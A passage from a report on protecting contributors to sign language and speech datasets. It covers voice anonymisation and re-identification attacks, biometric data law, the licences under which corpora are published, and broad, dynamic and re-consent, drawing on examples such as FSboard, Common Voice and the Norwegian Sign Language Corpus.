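Removing identity ought to be easier in speech, because listeners can understand the words without recognising the speaker. Voice anonymisation keeps the words but makes the recording sound like a different person, called a pseudo-speaker. A typical system splits the recording into the words, the pitch, and a list of numbers that describes the voice. It replaces those numbers with the pseudo-speaker's and generates new audio. A more drastic system transcribes the recording and has a synthetic voice read the text.

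Researchers compare voice anonymisation systems in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, which began in 2020. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 edition, for which 13 teams submitted 36 systems. The organisers assume that the attacker has some recordings of the person they are looking for and a copy of the anonymisation system. The attacker anonymises those recordings and trains a voice-matching model on about 364 hours of other people's anonymised speech, so that the model learns to detect whatever traces of a speaker remain.

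To decide whether two recordings come from the same person, the attacker needs a cut-off for how similar they must be. A low cut-off produces false matches, and a high one misses true matches. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where both mistakes occur at the same rate. At 0 percent the attacker is always right, and at 50 percent they do no better than chance, so a higher rate means better privacy. The challenge's test data has 997 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 20,653 pairs from different speakers. With an equal error rate of 20 percent, an attacker would find about 800 of the true matches along with some 4,100 false ones, which would be a useful shortlist but not proof of anyone's identity.

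The organisers sorted the systems into categories with minimum equal error rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Within each category, they ranked them by how well one model could still transcribe the speech and another could recognise its emotion. Systems that transcribe the speech and re-read the text hide the voice better than systems that convert the voice, but they keep less emotion. One team's two systems, in the 30 and 40 percent categories, may have privacy scores that are too high. They didn't follow the rules for disguising the speech that trains the attacker, and Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this can weaken the attacker.

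A voice anonymisation system's privacy score depends on how good the attacker used to test it is. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) asked teams to build attackers and took the lowest error rate that any of them achieved as the measure of privacy. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) found that the 2024 systems had leaks in features such as pitch that the equal error rate had missed. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (2026) specifies a stronger attacker for the 2026 edition. This is a serious problem for a public corpus because people keep the copies they have downloaded, and a recording that is safe from today's attackers may not be safe from future ones.

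The challenge doesn't cover every difficulty with corpora. Its 2024 rules require systems to anonymise each recording separately, so two clips from the same person don't share a recognisable new voice. But a corpus normally links each person's clips by a code, and publishing that code could let an attacker combine the evidence from hundreds of clips.

The 2026 plan covers English, French, Spanish and German, so it is little help to a project recording Hausa or Kanuri. Changing the voice may also remove some of the variety in accent and pronunciation that makes a corpus worth collecting. It doesn't change the words, so a speaker who mentions her name or home town can still be identified, as Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge. Common Voice's volunteers avoid that risk by reading out prepared sentences, but it remains when people chat freely.

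### Cloned voices and synthetic signers

Software that disguises people can also imitate them. A system that replaces a speaker's voice with an invented one can instead clone a real person's voice. Some entries to the 2024 challenge came close to doing this. One disguised speakers with voices picked at random from VoxCeleb, a collection of clips of well-known people talking in online videos.

The same applies to signing. *AnonySIGN* (2021) introduces a system that turns a video of a signer into a realistic video of an invented person making the same signs. It hides the contributor's appearance but not their personal signing style, which its developers left for future work. The appearance transfer method from 2024 can use a single image of someone to make that person's stick figure perform another signer's signs, and other software can turn the stick figure into video. Someone could use these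 tools to show Ines signing something she never signed.

A public corpus is useful to an impersonator because it has many clear recordings of one person, each matched to its meaning. Contributors have little protection beyond requests like that of Georg and colleagues, who ask that nobody create deepfakes of FSboard's signers. Disguising the recordings before release does help against impersonation, because nobody can clone a voice from audio that no longer contains it, even if a determined attacker could still work out who was speaking.

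### When a face or voice counts as biometric data

European and Illinois law both treat some face and voice data as biometric, depending on what someone does with a recording. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Article 4 defines biometric data as data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their identification. Under the regulation's introductory notes, a photograph doesn't automatically qualify.

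Ines's videos are personal data from the start because people can recognise her, but they aren't necessarily biometric data. If a later user runs face recognition on them to identify her, Article 9 applies to that user. The definition of biometric data includes behaviour, so someone who identifies her from the way she moves could also be processing biometric data, even if the file contains only a stick figure. The European Union of the Deaf's template contract is stricter because it treats a signer's expressions and movements as biometric whatever the contractor does with them.

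Article 9 also covers health data, which according to the introductory notes includes information about disability. A dataset that describes all its signers as deaf probably falls under Article 9 for this reason alone. Many deaf people see themselves as a cultural and linguistic minority, not as people with a medical condition (Bragg et al., 2021), so the health data label may be unwelcome. But it gives them stronger protection, because the collector needs explicit consent or another exception from the start.

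Tomashenko and colleagues say that voice recordings fall within the GDPR because they can reveal a speaker's identity, age, health and origin. This supports CLEAR Global over Mozilla on whether voice recordings are personal data. The voice-matching results also support CLEAR Global's position, at least for volunteers whose voices are available elsewhere online.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs, and an ordinary voice recording isn't a voiceprint until someone measures the voice. But courts have allowed people to sue over face scans made from photographs, so a company that extracts measurements from a video can't rely on the exclusion. A federal appeals court decided in 2024 that such measurements count only if they can identify the person. It is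 unclear whether the hand and face landmarks in a sign language dataset meet that test.

Before collecting any of these identifiers, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. Since 2024, an electronic signature has been enough for the release. A consent conversation entirely in ASL wouldn't satisfy the act, even if the signer understood it fully. State agencies, including state universities, are exempt. The act also forbids companies from selling the identifiers and requires companies to destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. A company couldn't easily meet that deadline for face measurements it had published in an open dataset.

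## The licences under which recordings are published

The conditions a team attaches to its files matter more when it can't hide who is in the recordings. When a university publishes the videos of Ines, the deaf teacher, its choice of licence largely determines whether a company can copy them, sell them or train a product on them. But a licence deals mainly with copyright, and most of contributors' worries are about other things.

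### What a public licence does

A public licence gives everyone permission in advance to copy and share a recording, on fixed conditions, so later users don't have to ask. Many datasets use the standard licences that Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, offers for free. Each licence is named after its conditions. BY means that users must credit the creator, and NC rules out commercial use. ND stops people from sharing altered versions, while SA lets them share them only under the same licence. The number at the end is the version, and 4.0 is the latest.

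Only someone who holds the rights to a recording can license it. If Ines films herself at home, she probably owns the copyright in her videos, so the university needs her to transfer it or authorise the licence. If a university employee films her in a studio, the university probably owns it. Some countries also give performers rights over recordings of their performances. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences covers those rights, so a careful contract deals with them as well as copyright. The text that people read aloud can also be under copyright, which is why Common Voice accepts only sentences that are free of copyright or that volunteers write themselves.

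Nobody checks that a licensor, the person or organisation granting the licence, has the right to grant it. Creative Commons keeps no register, and anyone can put its label on a file. Under section 5 of Creative Commons' *Attribution 4.0 International*, the full text of CC BY 4.0, the licensor doesn't guarantee that it owns the material. If the university released television footage of Ines under this licence without asking the broadcaster, the label would give users no rights in the footage, and a company that relied on it could face a claim from the broadcaster.

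A Creative Commons licence also lasts as long as the copyright. The licensor can stop offering the files, but people who have copies keep their permission. In the European Union and the United States, copyright usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. If Ines is 35, owns the copyright and lives to 85, the licence on her videos will last about 120 years.

New people can start using the dataset during that time. Under section 2, everyone who receives a copy automatically receives the licensor's permission, even if they got the copy from an earlier downloader years after the university took the dataset down. Users lose the permission only by breaking the conditions, for example by failing to give credit, and they regain it automatically if they correct the mistake within 30 days of discovering it.

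### From CC0 to use by application

Common Voice uses the most open terms, CC0. Under CC0 the owner gives up copyright altogether instead of setting conditions, so it isn't strictly a licence. A company may edit or sell a volunteer's clips, or train a voice assistant on them, without crediting anyone. CC0 also waives publicity and privacy rights in a person's image or likeness, as far as the law allows. It affects only the rights of whoever makes the dedication, so a collector can't use it to waive a volunteer's rights.

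Since October 2025, developers have had to create a Mozilla Data Collective account and accept the platform's terms of service to download Common Voice, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Mozilla can try to hold account holders to those terms, but CC0 doesn't stop them from passing the files on to people who haven't accepted any terms.

FSboard and JSL-DC use CC BY 4.0. A company may do anything with them that it could do with Common Voice, as long as it gives credit, links to the licence and says whether it changed the material. It could use a clip of a signer's face from FSboard in a paid course without owing royalties under the licence. The credit usually goes to the research team, because users only have to keep the names that the licensor supplies. A collector could supply the names, or preferred pseudonyms, of contributors who want credit.

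WLASL, the scraped dataset of ASL signs, is licensed under the Computational Use of Data Agreement, which Microsoft drafted for data intended for computer analysis. A company may train a model on the videos and sell it, because the agreement does not restrict results, which include trained models that contain no more than a trivial part of the data. The company may not put the clips in an advertisement or a video dictionary, and anyone it gives the data to must accept the same agreement. However, WLASL's GitHub page says the data is for academic and computational use only and forbids commercial use, which conflicts with the agreement. Neither text can settle whether a company may use the scraped clips commercially, because the copyright in them stays with whoever already owned it.

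How2Sign is 79 hours of video of 11 people signing in ASL. Its licence is CC BY-NC 4.0, so a company may study the videos but not build a product for sale from them. The public part of the DGS Corpus, the German Sign Language collection, has its own terms, which also rule out commercial use. Creative Commons' *Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 4.0 International* excludes uses "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This depends on the purpose of the use, so a company's research laboratory may be allowed to use the recordings. In *SignAvatars*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned videos from WLASL, How2Sign, the DGS Corpus and other collections into 3D models of the signers' bodies, hands and faces. Some of the team worked at Tencent AI Lab, part of a large Chinese technology company. Publishing such research can be non-commercial,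 but using the same recordings to build a signing avatar for sale would almost certainly be commercial.

The most restricted recordings covered here are the conversations and private meetings in the Norwegian Sign Language Corpus. According to Ferrara, anyone who wants them must send the corpus manager a plan for how they will use the data. The licence is academic and non-commercial, so a company can't use the recordings for a product.

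| Recordings | Terms | May a company use them to build a product for sale? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | CC0 | Yes | None in CC0 itself |
| FSboard and JSL-DC | CC BY 4.0 | Yes | Give credit |
| WLASL | Computational Use of Data Agreement | Yes under the agreement, no under the notice on GitHub | Use only for analysis by computer |
| How2Sign | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No | Non-commercial use, with credit |
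| DGS Corpus, public part | Its own terms | No | Non-commercial use |
| Norwegian corpus, retellings, stories and public events | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | No | Same licence for altered versions |
| Norwegian corpus, conversations and private meetings | Academic licence | No | Send a plan to the corpus manager |

A "no" in the table does not rule out every such use, because Creative Commons licences apply only where a user would otherwise need the owner's permission, and copyright law allows some uses without it. Japan permits most machine analysis of copyrighted works, even for profit. The European Union allows commercial data mining of works that people can lawfully access unless the owner has objected, and it is unclear whether choosing a non-commercial licence counts as an objection. American courts have differed on whether training a model is fair use. A company might therefore decide that it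 can legally train on How2Sign despite its licence. The academic licence for the Norwegian conversations gives better protection in practice, because nobody gets the files without first dealing with a person.

### What CC BY 4.0 leaves to the contributor

Contributors may fear mockery, impersonation or exposure more than copying. The law deals with these harms through moral rights, privacy rights and publicity rights. Privacy rights limit what others may do with someone's image and details of their personal life, and publicity rights let people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. These rights vary by country, and some countries barely recognise them.

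Section 2(b) of CC BY 4.0 excludes privacy, publicity and similar personality rights from the licence, so permission to copy a video doesn't include permission to violate the signer's privacy. But the licensor agrees not to assert any such rights it holds, to the extent necessary for people to use the material as the licence allows.

The effect on Ines depends on who the licensor is. If the university publishes her videos, she is a third party. Creative Commons explains that a licence doesn't affect third parties' rights and that users must ask them for any permission they need. If she posts a video under CC BY 4.0 herself, she is the licensor and gives up part of her protection. Creative Commons gives the example of someone who licenses a photograph of themselves and then can't use their right to privacy to have it removed from further distribution. A project that asks contributors to license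 their own recordings may therefore leave them with fewer rights than one that is itself the licensor, even though it appears to give them more control. This also depends on the consent form, where contributors can sign away their rights.

### Does the licence protect a signer's honour?

Takaki and colleagues write that a "key agreement" of the licence for JSL-DC is that no use may infringe the participants' moral rights, particularly by harming their honour or reputation. The text of the licence, CC BY 4.0, doesn't support this. Section 3, which sets the conditions users must meet, covers credit, notices and the terms for altered versions, but doesn't mention honour or reputation. The signers keep any moral rights they have under national law, but the licence adds nothing to them.

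The misunderstanding may come from the earlier version 3.0, which prohibited users from distorting a work in ways that would harm the original author's honour or reputation. While Creative Commons was drafting version 4.0, someone proposed that it should support moral rights more actively. The drafting wiki page *4.0/Moral rights* lists the objection that this would make the licence contradict itself.

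If a comedy channel edited JSL-DC clips to make fun of a signer's expressions, she would have to rely on the law of moral rights, defamation or privacy, because the licence does not require users to respect her honour. If it did, the channel would automatically lose its permission and the copyright owner could demand that it take the video down. Japan gives moral rights to performers as well as authors, but a court might not treat a single sign, copied from a reference video, as a work or a performance. In the United States, the main federal law on moral rights covers paintings, sculptures and similar works, and excludes films.

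CC BY 4.0 forbids users to suggest that the licensor, or anyone the licensor names for credit, endorses them. A company therefore can't present the research team as a supporter in its advertising, but this rule doesn't cover signers whom the team leaves unnamed. Contributors who hear that the licence protects their reputation may agree to more risk than they realise.

### Three requests to FSboard's users

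Georg and colleagues ask users of FSboard to blur signers' faces in publications, and not to try to identify the signers or create and publish deepfakes of them. Creative Commons allows licensors to make "special requests" like these and encourages users to respect reasonable ones, but the licence doesn't require users to follow them.

Blurring signers' faces is the hardest to enforce. The licence lets anyone reproduce the videos in whole or in part, so a researcher who prints an unblurred frame hasn't broken it. The signers also agreed to the publication of their faces, which would weaken a privacy claim. Journals and conferences could enforce blurring more effectively by making it a condition of publication. Georg and colleagues set an example by blurring the faces in their own paper.

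The European and Illinois rules on biometric data might help against attempts to identify signers. If a company ran face recognition on a signer's videos without her permission, she could complain to a regulator in Europe or sue in Illinois. But neither law would help her if a former classmate recognised her in the videos.

The signers' legal position is strongest against deepfakes. They aren't the licensors, so the licence leaves their publicity and privacy rights intact unless they gave up those rights in the consent process. In many American states, a signer could sue a company that used a synthetic version of her in an advertisement. Since 2025, it has also been a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes of real people without their consent. Still, she would have to discover the video, find out who made it and probably pay a lawyer. Google, which funded and released FSboard, couldn't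 cancel the deepfake maker's licence because the maker had ignored the request.

Google could have turned its requests into binding conditions by choosing other terms. *NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026), a report on new kinds of open licence, describes the Responsible AI Licences proposed in 2018, which forbid particular uses. CLEAR Global similarly makes people who download its TWB Voice recordings agree to train only speech recognition models with them. Under such terms, a collector can take action for breach without waiting for a contributor to sue. But the collector still has to find out what users are doing with the files, and someone who wants to make an anonymous deepfake will ignore requests and conditions alike.

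### What a licence cost the FSboard team

Restrictive licences make it harder to find out whether a model works. Before FSboard, the largest dataset of fingerspelling was ChicagoFSWild+, with 14 hours of clips from 260 signers, taken from videos on the web. Georg and colleagues report that they couldn't test their model on it for comparison "due to licensing", but they don't explain which condition prevented this.

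The FSboard model had a character error rate of 11.1 percent on FSboard's test set, while the model published with ChicagoFSWild+ had 37.7 percent on its test set. FSboard's clips are complete phrases, but the ChicagoFSWild+ clips are taken from the middle of longer signing in web videos, where people spell faster and less carefully because the context helps the viewer. Even human viewers got 13.9 percent of characters wrong when they saw the web clips in isolation. Testing the FSboard model on the ChicagoFSWild+ clips would have shown how much of the improvement came from a better model and better training data, and how much from easier videos. That would be useful to Deaf people who might use a fingerspelling keyboard.

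FSboard's own licence lets a team with access to ChicagoFSWild+ train on FSboard without asking Google. Google also used FSboard for a public competition on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a task. The best entry, built under limits on model size and speed, had an error rate of 16.4 percent, which gave Georg and colleagues a result to compare their own model with.

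Open licences can also help the people a dataset is meant for. Takaki and colleagues are using JSL-DC in a game in which players burst bubbles by signing the right word. A local deaf school wants the game to help hearing parents learn to communicate with their deaf children, and has asked for another version to teach English vocabulary to its ninth-grade class. A university can build these under a non-commercial licence, but a small deaf-owned company couldn't sell a similar app. Such a licence therefore excludes some of the businesses that deaf people might most like to see, while the largest companies can often afford to collect their own data.

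### Why the Norwegian corpus is less open

Some of Ferrara's recordings reveal much more about people than others do, so she licensed parts of the corpus differently. The retellings, some personal stories and the public events are under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, so that deaf people outside universities can use them, for example to make teaching materials. The conversations have an academic licence, which protects the signers and anyone they mention. The plans that applicants submit also let the manager keep track of who uses the corpus and for what.

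The split matches the restrictions to the sensitivity of each recording, which a single licence couldn't do. Ferrara treats the signers' personal details the same way, publishing summaries of their gender, age, where they live and when they learned Norwegian Sign Language. Researchers who want to know more, such as which languages a signer's family used, have to ask the manager, who decides case by case.

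Ferrara also withheld the roughly 410 annotation files, which label the signs in each stretch of video. This was partly because one person does most of the annotation, and waiting for it to be finished would have delayed the videos by many years. Developers also use annotations to train AI models, and Ferrara judged that many such projects involve few deaf people and don't reflect what their communities want. As a hearing researcher from abroad, she didn't think it was her place to help them. A non-commercial project from within the deaf community could still get the files.

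Restricting the annotations makes AI training slower and more expensive, but doesn't prevent it. A university team could label the open videos itself, and models can learn something about signing from unlabelled video. Linguists with no interest in AI also have to write to the manager for the annotations. One manager judges which projects serve deaf people, although Ferrara herself argues, citing the CARE principles for Indigenous data, that deaf communities should have authority over such decisions.

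### Licences that treat users differently

Creative Commons licences offer everyone the same terms, which Tarkowski argues is fair in theory but not in practice. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company can download the same recordings of an African language under the same licence, but the company has the computers, money and staff to turn them into a product and take the market before local developers have finished. In this view, open licences mostly benefit those who already have the most resources, and a community that recorded its language for free may end up paying for products made from the recordings.

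The legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino led the development of the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) in response to this, in consultation with African language communities. It builds on Creative Commons licensing, but a user's obligations depend on their location and economic position, with better terms for those in the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Nairobi researcher would have lighter obligations than the multinational for the same recordings.

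Tarkowski calls NOODL an experiment, and as of April 2026 only one dataset used it. No evidence yet shows whether it brings money or technology back to speakers. Because the licence depends on location, companies may also try to get around it, for instance when a large company downloads through a small local partner. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned Tarkowski's report and runs projects that supported the licence's development, so the report isn't fully independent, though Tarkowski is frank about how little NOODL has been used.

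The Māori organisation Te Hiku Media had already taken a related approach with its Kaitiakitanga Licence. Under the Māori principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, an organisation looks after language data on behalf of the community, and benefits from its use should flow back to the people it came from. The licence states that by simply publishing everything, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world." This objection applies even when every speaker has given informed consent and been paid well, because it concerns what happens to the language as a whole.

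Both licences depend on copyright or contract to bind users, so they share the weaknesses of other restrictive terms. Where the law lets a company analyse recordings without permission, the company may be able to ignore a duty to share benefits. Restrictions also make it harder to combine datasets, which matters for languages that have few recordings. The licences are probably most useful when a community has recordings that a company can't easily collect elsewhere, because the company then has a reason to negotiate.

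### Mozilla Data Collective

A language community that wants to set its own terms also needs somewhere to host the files and a way to control access. Mozilla Data Collective provides both. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025) announced the platform's launch in November 2025, after an early version had opened in September. Dataset owners keep ownership, choose an open licence or write their own terms, and can charge for access. They receive the whole fee, and the downloader pays the platform an extra 5 percent.

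Dataset owners on Mozilla Data Collective can restrict use to research or education, limit it to certain regions, or only require credit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026). The platform reviews every organisation and dataset. It rejects copyrighted material if the uploader doesn't have the rights to it, and doesn't accept fair use as a justification. A scraped collection like WLASL would have difficulty being accepted under this policy.

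The Mozilla Foundation (2026) reports that by May 2026 more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets on the platform, which had become a separate British company. The platform had also added a function that lets owners approve each download request, similar to what Ferrara does by hand. The payment function was still listed as "coming soon" in that announcement, although paid access had been presented as part of the platform at its launch six months earlier.

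Besides legal safeguards, the platform has technical ones, including hidden watermarks that can help trace a copied file and tags that differ for each user, which might let an owner tell whose copy leaked. A Creative Commons licence provides no such technical safeguards. However, they don't let an owner see what happens inside a company once it has the files.

Mozilla often uses "data contributors" to mean the people and organisations that upload datasets, who may not be the people recorded. If a university uploaded Ines's videos, it would set the price and receive the fee, and Ines would get a share only if her contract with the university provided for one. The platform gives a community control over its recordings if the community owns the dataset, but if a university or company owns it, the platform mainly strengthens that owner's position.

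Common Voice remains under CC0 alongside the new platform, Mozilla Data Collective. Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, an account of a talk on the platform, describes Common Voice as continuing unchanged while the platform serves communities that want something other than full openness. Mozilla told volunteers in 2025 that existing datasets would keep CC0, that new versions would come out through the platform, and that Common Voice would offer language communities other licences, including CC BY, CC BY-SA and NOODL. Volunteers can't move their old clips to one of these, because Mozilla can't take back a CC0 release. The Mozilla Foundation's *common_voice_17_0* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, is now empty, but anyone who downloaded the files can still publish them elsewhere.

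## Later uses and the right to withdraw

In 2008 a Dutch team was about to put the Corpus NGT online for anyone to watch and reuse. The corpus contained about 75 hours of Sign Language of the Netherlands, signed by about 100 people. In *Open access to sign language corpora* (2008), Onno Crasborn, one of the linguists behind the corpus, questioned whether the signers could really have given informed consent. He wrote that informed consent requires a person to have the legal capacity to agree, be free from pressure and be able to make an informed decision. A corpus team can usually ensure the first two. Crasborn doubted that anyone could make an informed decision, because the videos might stay available forever while the technology for analysing them kept changing.

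Crasborn imagined face recognition on every home computer, combined with software that turns signing into text. A stranger could then look up what a particular person had said in a recorded conversation. Face recognition has since become an ordinary feature of phone photo albums. He also noticed people happily posting family pictures on Facebook, and wondered whether they would regret it in ten or twenty years. Signers in a corpus have even less control, because they don't choose and upload each clip themselves.

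He returned to the subject in a 2010 article on what informed consent means in the internet age. *Community Input on Re-consenting for Data Sharing* (2016), by Chen Pichler, Hochgesang and colleagues, describes the safeguards in that article. The team made sure signers knew that their videos would be free online permanently. It also gave them a DVD of their own footage so that they could ask for passages to be left out of the corpus.

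Under a permissive licence such as CC BY 4.0, nobody can list on the day of filming all the ways others will use a recording. A contributor's consent is therefore informed only if they can understand what they are agreeing to without knowing those uses.

Old recordings can also reveal new information about the people in them. Nogel (2026), in *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI*, notes that researchers can analyse stored genetic data repeatedly as their models improve. Similarly, someone could later use a voice clip collected for speech recognition to estimate the speaker's age or health.

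### What biobanks mean by broad consent

Medical ethicists have argued about this problem at length because of biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for studies not yet planned. Biobanks commonly ask for broad consent, agreement to a wide class of future uses. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026), a review of biobanking guidelines, describes broad consent as the internationally endorsed default.

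Critics of broad consent object that people can't be informed about studies that don't exist yet. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, reply that accepting this objection would mean turning away people who want to give broad consent. They cite a survey of German cancer patients in which most preferred broad consent, and consent to each study separately was the least popular option. Bruns and Winkler add that more information doesn't reliably produce more understanding, since people in clinical trials often can't repeat the aims or risks explained to them.

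These are good arguments, but they support something much narrower than an open licence. In Bruns and Winkler's version of broad consent, people agree to certain kinds of research under ethical oversight. They can withdraw at any time, and researchers usually have to ask them again if a study falls outside the original agreement. American rules for federally funded research have allowed broad consent since 2018, and an ethics board usually reviews each new use, according to *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*. Under CC BY 4.0, recordings can be used for any purpose, nobody reviews the uses, and withdrawing can't remove every copy. The case for broad consent in biobanks therefore supports the academic licence for the Norwegian conversations better than it supports public downloads, because the corpus manager sees each applicant's plan.

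Having reviewers approve access doesn't solve everything either. UK Biobank holds genetic and health data from half a million volunteers and approves the researchers who use it. Barn (2025) argues in *Consent and its discontents* that the project's leaflets explained health research mainly through examples about disease and treatment. Approved users have included insurers and companies that sell genetic tests, and research on the data contributed to scores that clinics use to screen embryos for predicted intelligence. Barn infers what the volunteers understood from the documents they received, which is weaker evidence than interviews. But sign language projects could easily have the same problem. Contributors to ASL Citizen, for example, knew they were helping to build a dictionary, which is a very reassuring use.

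### Agreeing to the release itself

Someone who supports open datasets could answer that contributors consent to the release and don't need to know each use. Ines would need to understand that anyone may take her videos and use them for purposes she dislikes, and that nobody can recall them. She can understand this today. People who publish a memoir make a similar decision, since strangers may quote it, mock it or misread it for decades.

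This answer is reasonable and treats Ines as an adult who can accept an uncertain risk. Robinson (2010) discusses paternalism as one of the problems when linguists ask people who have never used the internet about putting recordings online. Refusing to let them decide also fails to respect them.

But being told that a release is public isn't enough to understand it. A team could ask Ines to describe a use of her videos that she would hate. If she can think of one, such as a company's avatar that takes work from deaf interpreters, and still wants to take part, her consent is about as informed as consent to publication can be. The Dutch signers of 2008 would have found it hard to describe a deepfake, even if they understood that their videos would be online. Their consent may have been valid when they gave it but be a poor guide to what they want now. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal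 cohort study* cites research which found that people's preferences when they join a biobank don't reliably predict their later opinions.

### Asking about every use

Under dynamic consent, people hear about each new study, usually through an app or website, and accept or reject it. Bruns and Winkler doubt that this respects people more than broad consent does. They imagine a donor who allows one genetic study but rejects another because of an unconscious bias against the woman who seems to be leading it. They argue that researchers have no duty to honour such a choice. They also point out that a biobank can tell people about every study without asking permission for each one, and that people who dislike what they learn can withdraw.

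The argument about Melvin is less convincing for recordings. Researchers can remove his name from his genetic data, though they may not be able to make it fully anonymous. Ines's videos, however, show her face. Most people would accept that she may refuse to be photographed for a bad reason or for no reason. The point about keeping people informed applies just as well to recordings, and informing them would take much less work than asking for permission each time.

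Either approach requires the collector to know who is using the recordings. Under CC BY 4.0, users don't have to tell anyone that they are using them. Mozilla Data Collective now lets dataset owners approve each download, and a host that did this could tell contributors who is using their recordings. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* proposes a similar system for medical data, called dynamic broad consent. People would agree once, get regular reports on finished and planned studies, and be able to withdraw from all or some of them. According to *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis*, dynamic consent so far exists mostly in pilot projects, and its problems include unequal access to technology and people getting tired of requests.

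### Asking again when things have changed

A project can also use re-consent, which means asking contributors again only when there is a reason to. *When does broad consent expire?* (Ikhane, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) examines when that should happen. Starting in 2001, people in Ibadan, Nigeria, donated samples to an international genetics project. Scientists can now turn such samples into stem cells, which was not possible when the donors agreed. The donations were anonymous, so the team could not ask the donors and instead spoke to 31 community members, community advisory board members and bioethicists.

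Their answers ranged from renewing consent every five years to treating it as valid for 50 or 100 years. They agreed more on the factors that should matter, which were the age of the consent and how much the new use differed from anything the donors could have expected. Ikhane and colleagues used these factors to define four levels, from cases where researchers may presume the consent is still valid to cases where they must seek new consent. Some of the team had worked on the original project, which may have made people reluctant to criticise it.

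The same reasoning applies to recordings. A linguist who studies word order in videos from 2007 is doing roughly what the signers expected, even after almost twenty years. A company that uses last year's videos to make a signing avatar may need to ask the signers again because the use is so different.

The Norwegian Sign Language Corpus is the clearest example of re-consent. Three of its four datasets date from before the GDPR took effect in Norway in 2018. Rolf Halvorsen filmed four signers for his doctoral research in 2007. A pilot project filmed seven signers aged 61 to 74 in 2015, and a third project filmed 21 more in 2017 and 2018. The signers had all agreed to long-term use of their recordings in research and teaching, but the consent process didn't account for the GDPR or newer technology.

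Ferrara decided to contact the signers from these projects, 32 people at most, and ask them to accept or refuse an online archive under the new rules. She describes this as "time-consuming, but worthwhile", since everything in the corpus is now available on terms that meet the same legal standard. It also let people reconsider in the internet age, as few could have had AI training in mind when the oldest recordings were made.

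Ferrara's experience shows that a small team can re-consent a few dozen people. She doesn't report how many people refused, had died or couldn't be found, so it's unclear how much of a corpus others might lose by trying. The signers were also active members of a small deaf community, which probably made them easier to find. UK Biobank would have to contact half a million people, and Barn thinks cost was a plausible reason for choosing broad consent.

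Chen Pichler and colleagues had a harder task. Between 1991 and 1999, researchers in the United States filmed four deaf children of deaf parents from the age of about one and a half to four. The parents consented to the filming but not to sharing the videos. By 2016, the children were adults who had moved away. The videos also showed neighbours, friends and research assistants, many of whom had never signed a consent form and had left no contact details.

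Before contacting anyone, the team held two focus groups with deaf adults, relatives of deaf children, researchers and assistants. Most people supported sharing the videos through academic archives, and parents worried more about their children's videos than their own. They also wanted to hear from researchers after filming. One parent had agreed to everything on the form but added, "Don't come and film us then just disappear." The groups didn't agree on what to do with recordings of people who had died or couldn't be found. If a child wanted to withdraw, participants suggested that researchers stop analysing the videos but keep them until the child turned 18 and could decide.

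### Choices before the release

Contributors have the most control before publication, because a refusal at that stage applies to every copy. The German DGS Corpus team used this period well. *Eine faire Gestaltung der Nutzungsrechte der Daten aus dem DGS-Korpus-Projekt*, a poster by Hanke, Hong and colleagues on the fair design of usage rights, describes how the team filmed 330 signers between 2009 and 2012. Signers ticked separate boxes to allow non-commercial teaching materials, non-commercial cultural uses and the sharing of their contact details with other researchers. Any other use, including commercial use, needed a further contract.

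Signers could also ask the team to leave out passages before it released their recordings. The poster reports 60 exclusions, which removed 48 minutes out of about 125 hours, or less than one percent of the material. Of these exclusions, 23 came from free conversation, and 22 were because of names or name signs. If a signer didn't reply within four weeks, the team treated the recordings as released. Treating silence as approval is acceptable as a last check on consent that people have already given, but it would be a bad way to get consent in the first place.

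The idea of withdrawing may confuse some contributors. Palfreyman (2020), in *Managing sign language data from fieldwork*, describes filming deaf Indonesians, many of whom had little schooling and no experience of research. He filmed people first and then explained in sign language how he would use the recordings, so that they knew what they were agreeing to. Telling them that they could change their minds later caused confusion, because they had only just said yes. He asked local deaf leaders to tell him if anyone had concerns. That gave signers someone nearby to talk to in their own language, although anyone who wanted to keep an objection from the leader would need another way to reach Palfreyman.

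### Withdrawal under the GDPR

Under Article 7 of the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal affects only later uses of the data. Article 17 then requires the organisation to delete the data, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it.

Many organisations have a legal ground other than consent, which is only one of several in the GDPR. Barn explains that UK Biobank asks volunteers for consent to take part, but relies on its legitimate interests and the public interest to process their data. Withdrawing consent doesn't remove those grounds. People can object under Article 21, but the organisation can sometimes refuse. Ines should therefore ask the university which legal ground it relies on, because a form can be headed "consent" even when the university relies on another ground.

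The GDPR also generally allows organisations to reuse data for scientific research, even if they collected it for something else. Under its introductory notes, people can consent to "certain areas of scientific research" when researchers can't yet be more specific. Researchers can also refuse to delete data if deletion would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. But European regulators still apply the right to withdraw to research. If the university's only legal ground is Ines's consent, it has to stop using her videos when she withdraws. Consent to areas of research also doesn't cover advertising, which CC BY 4.0 allows.

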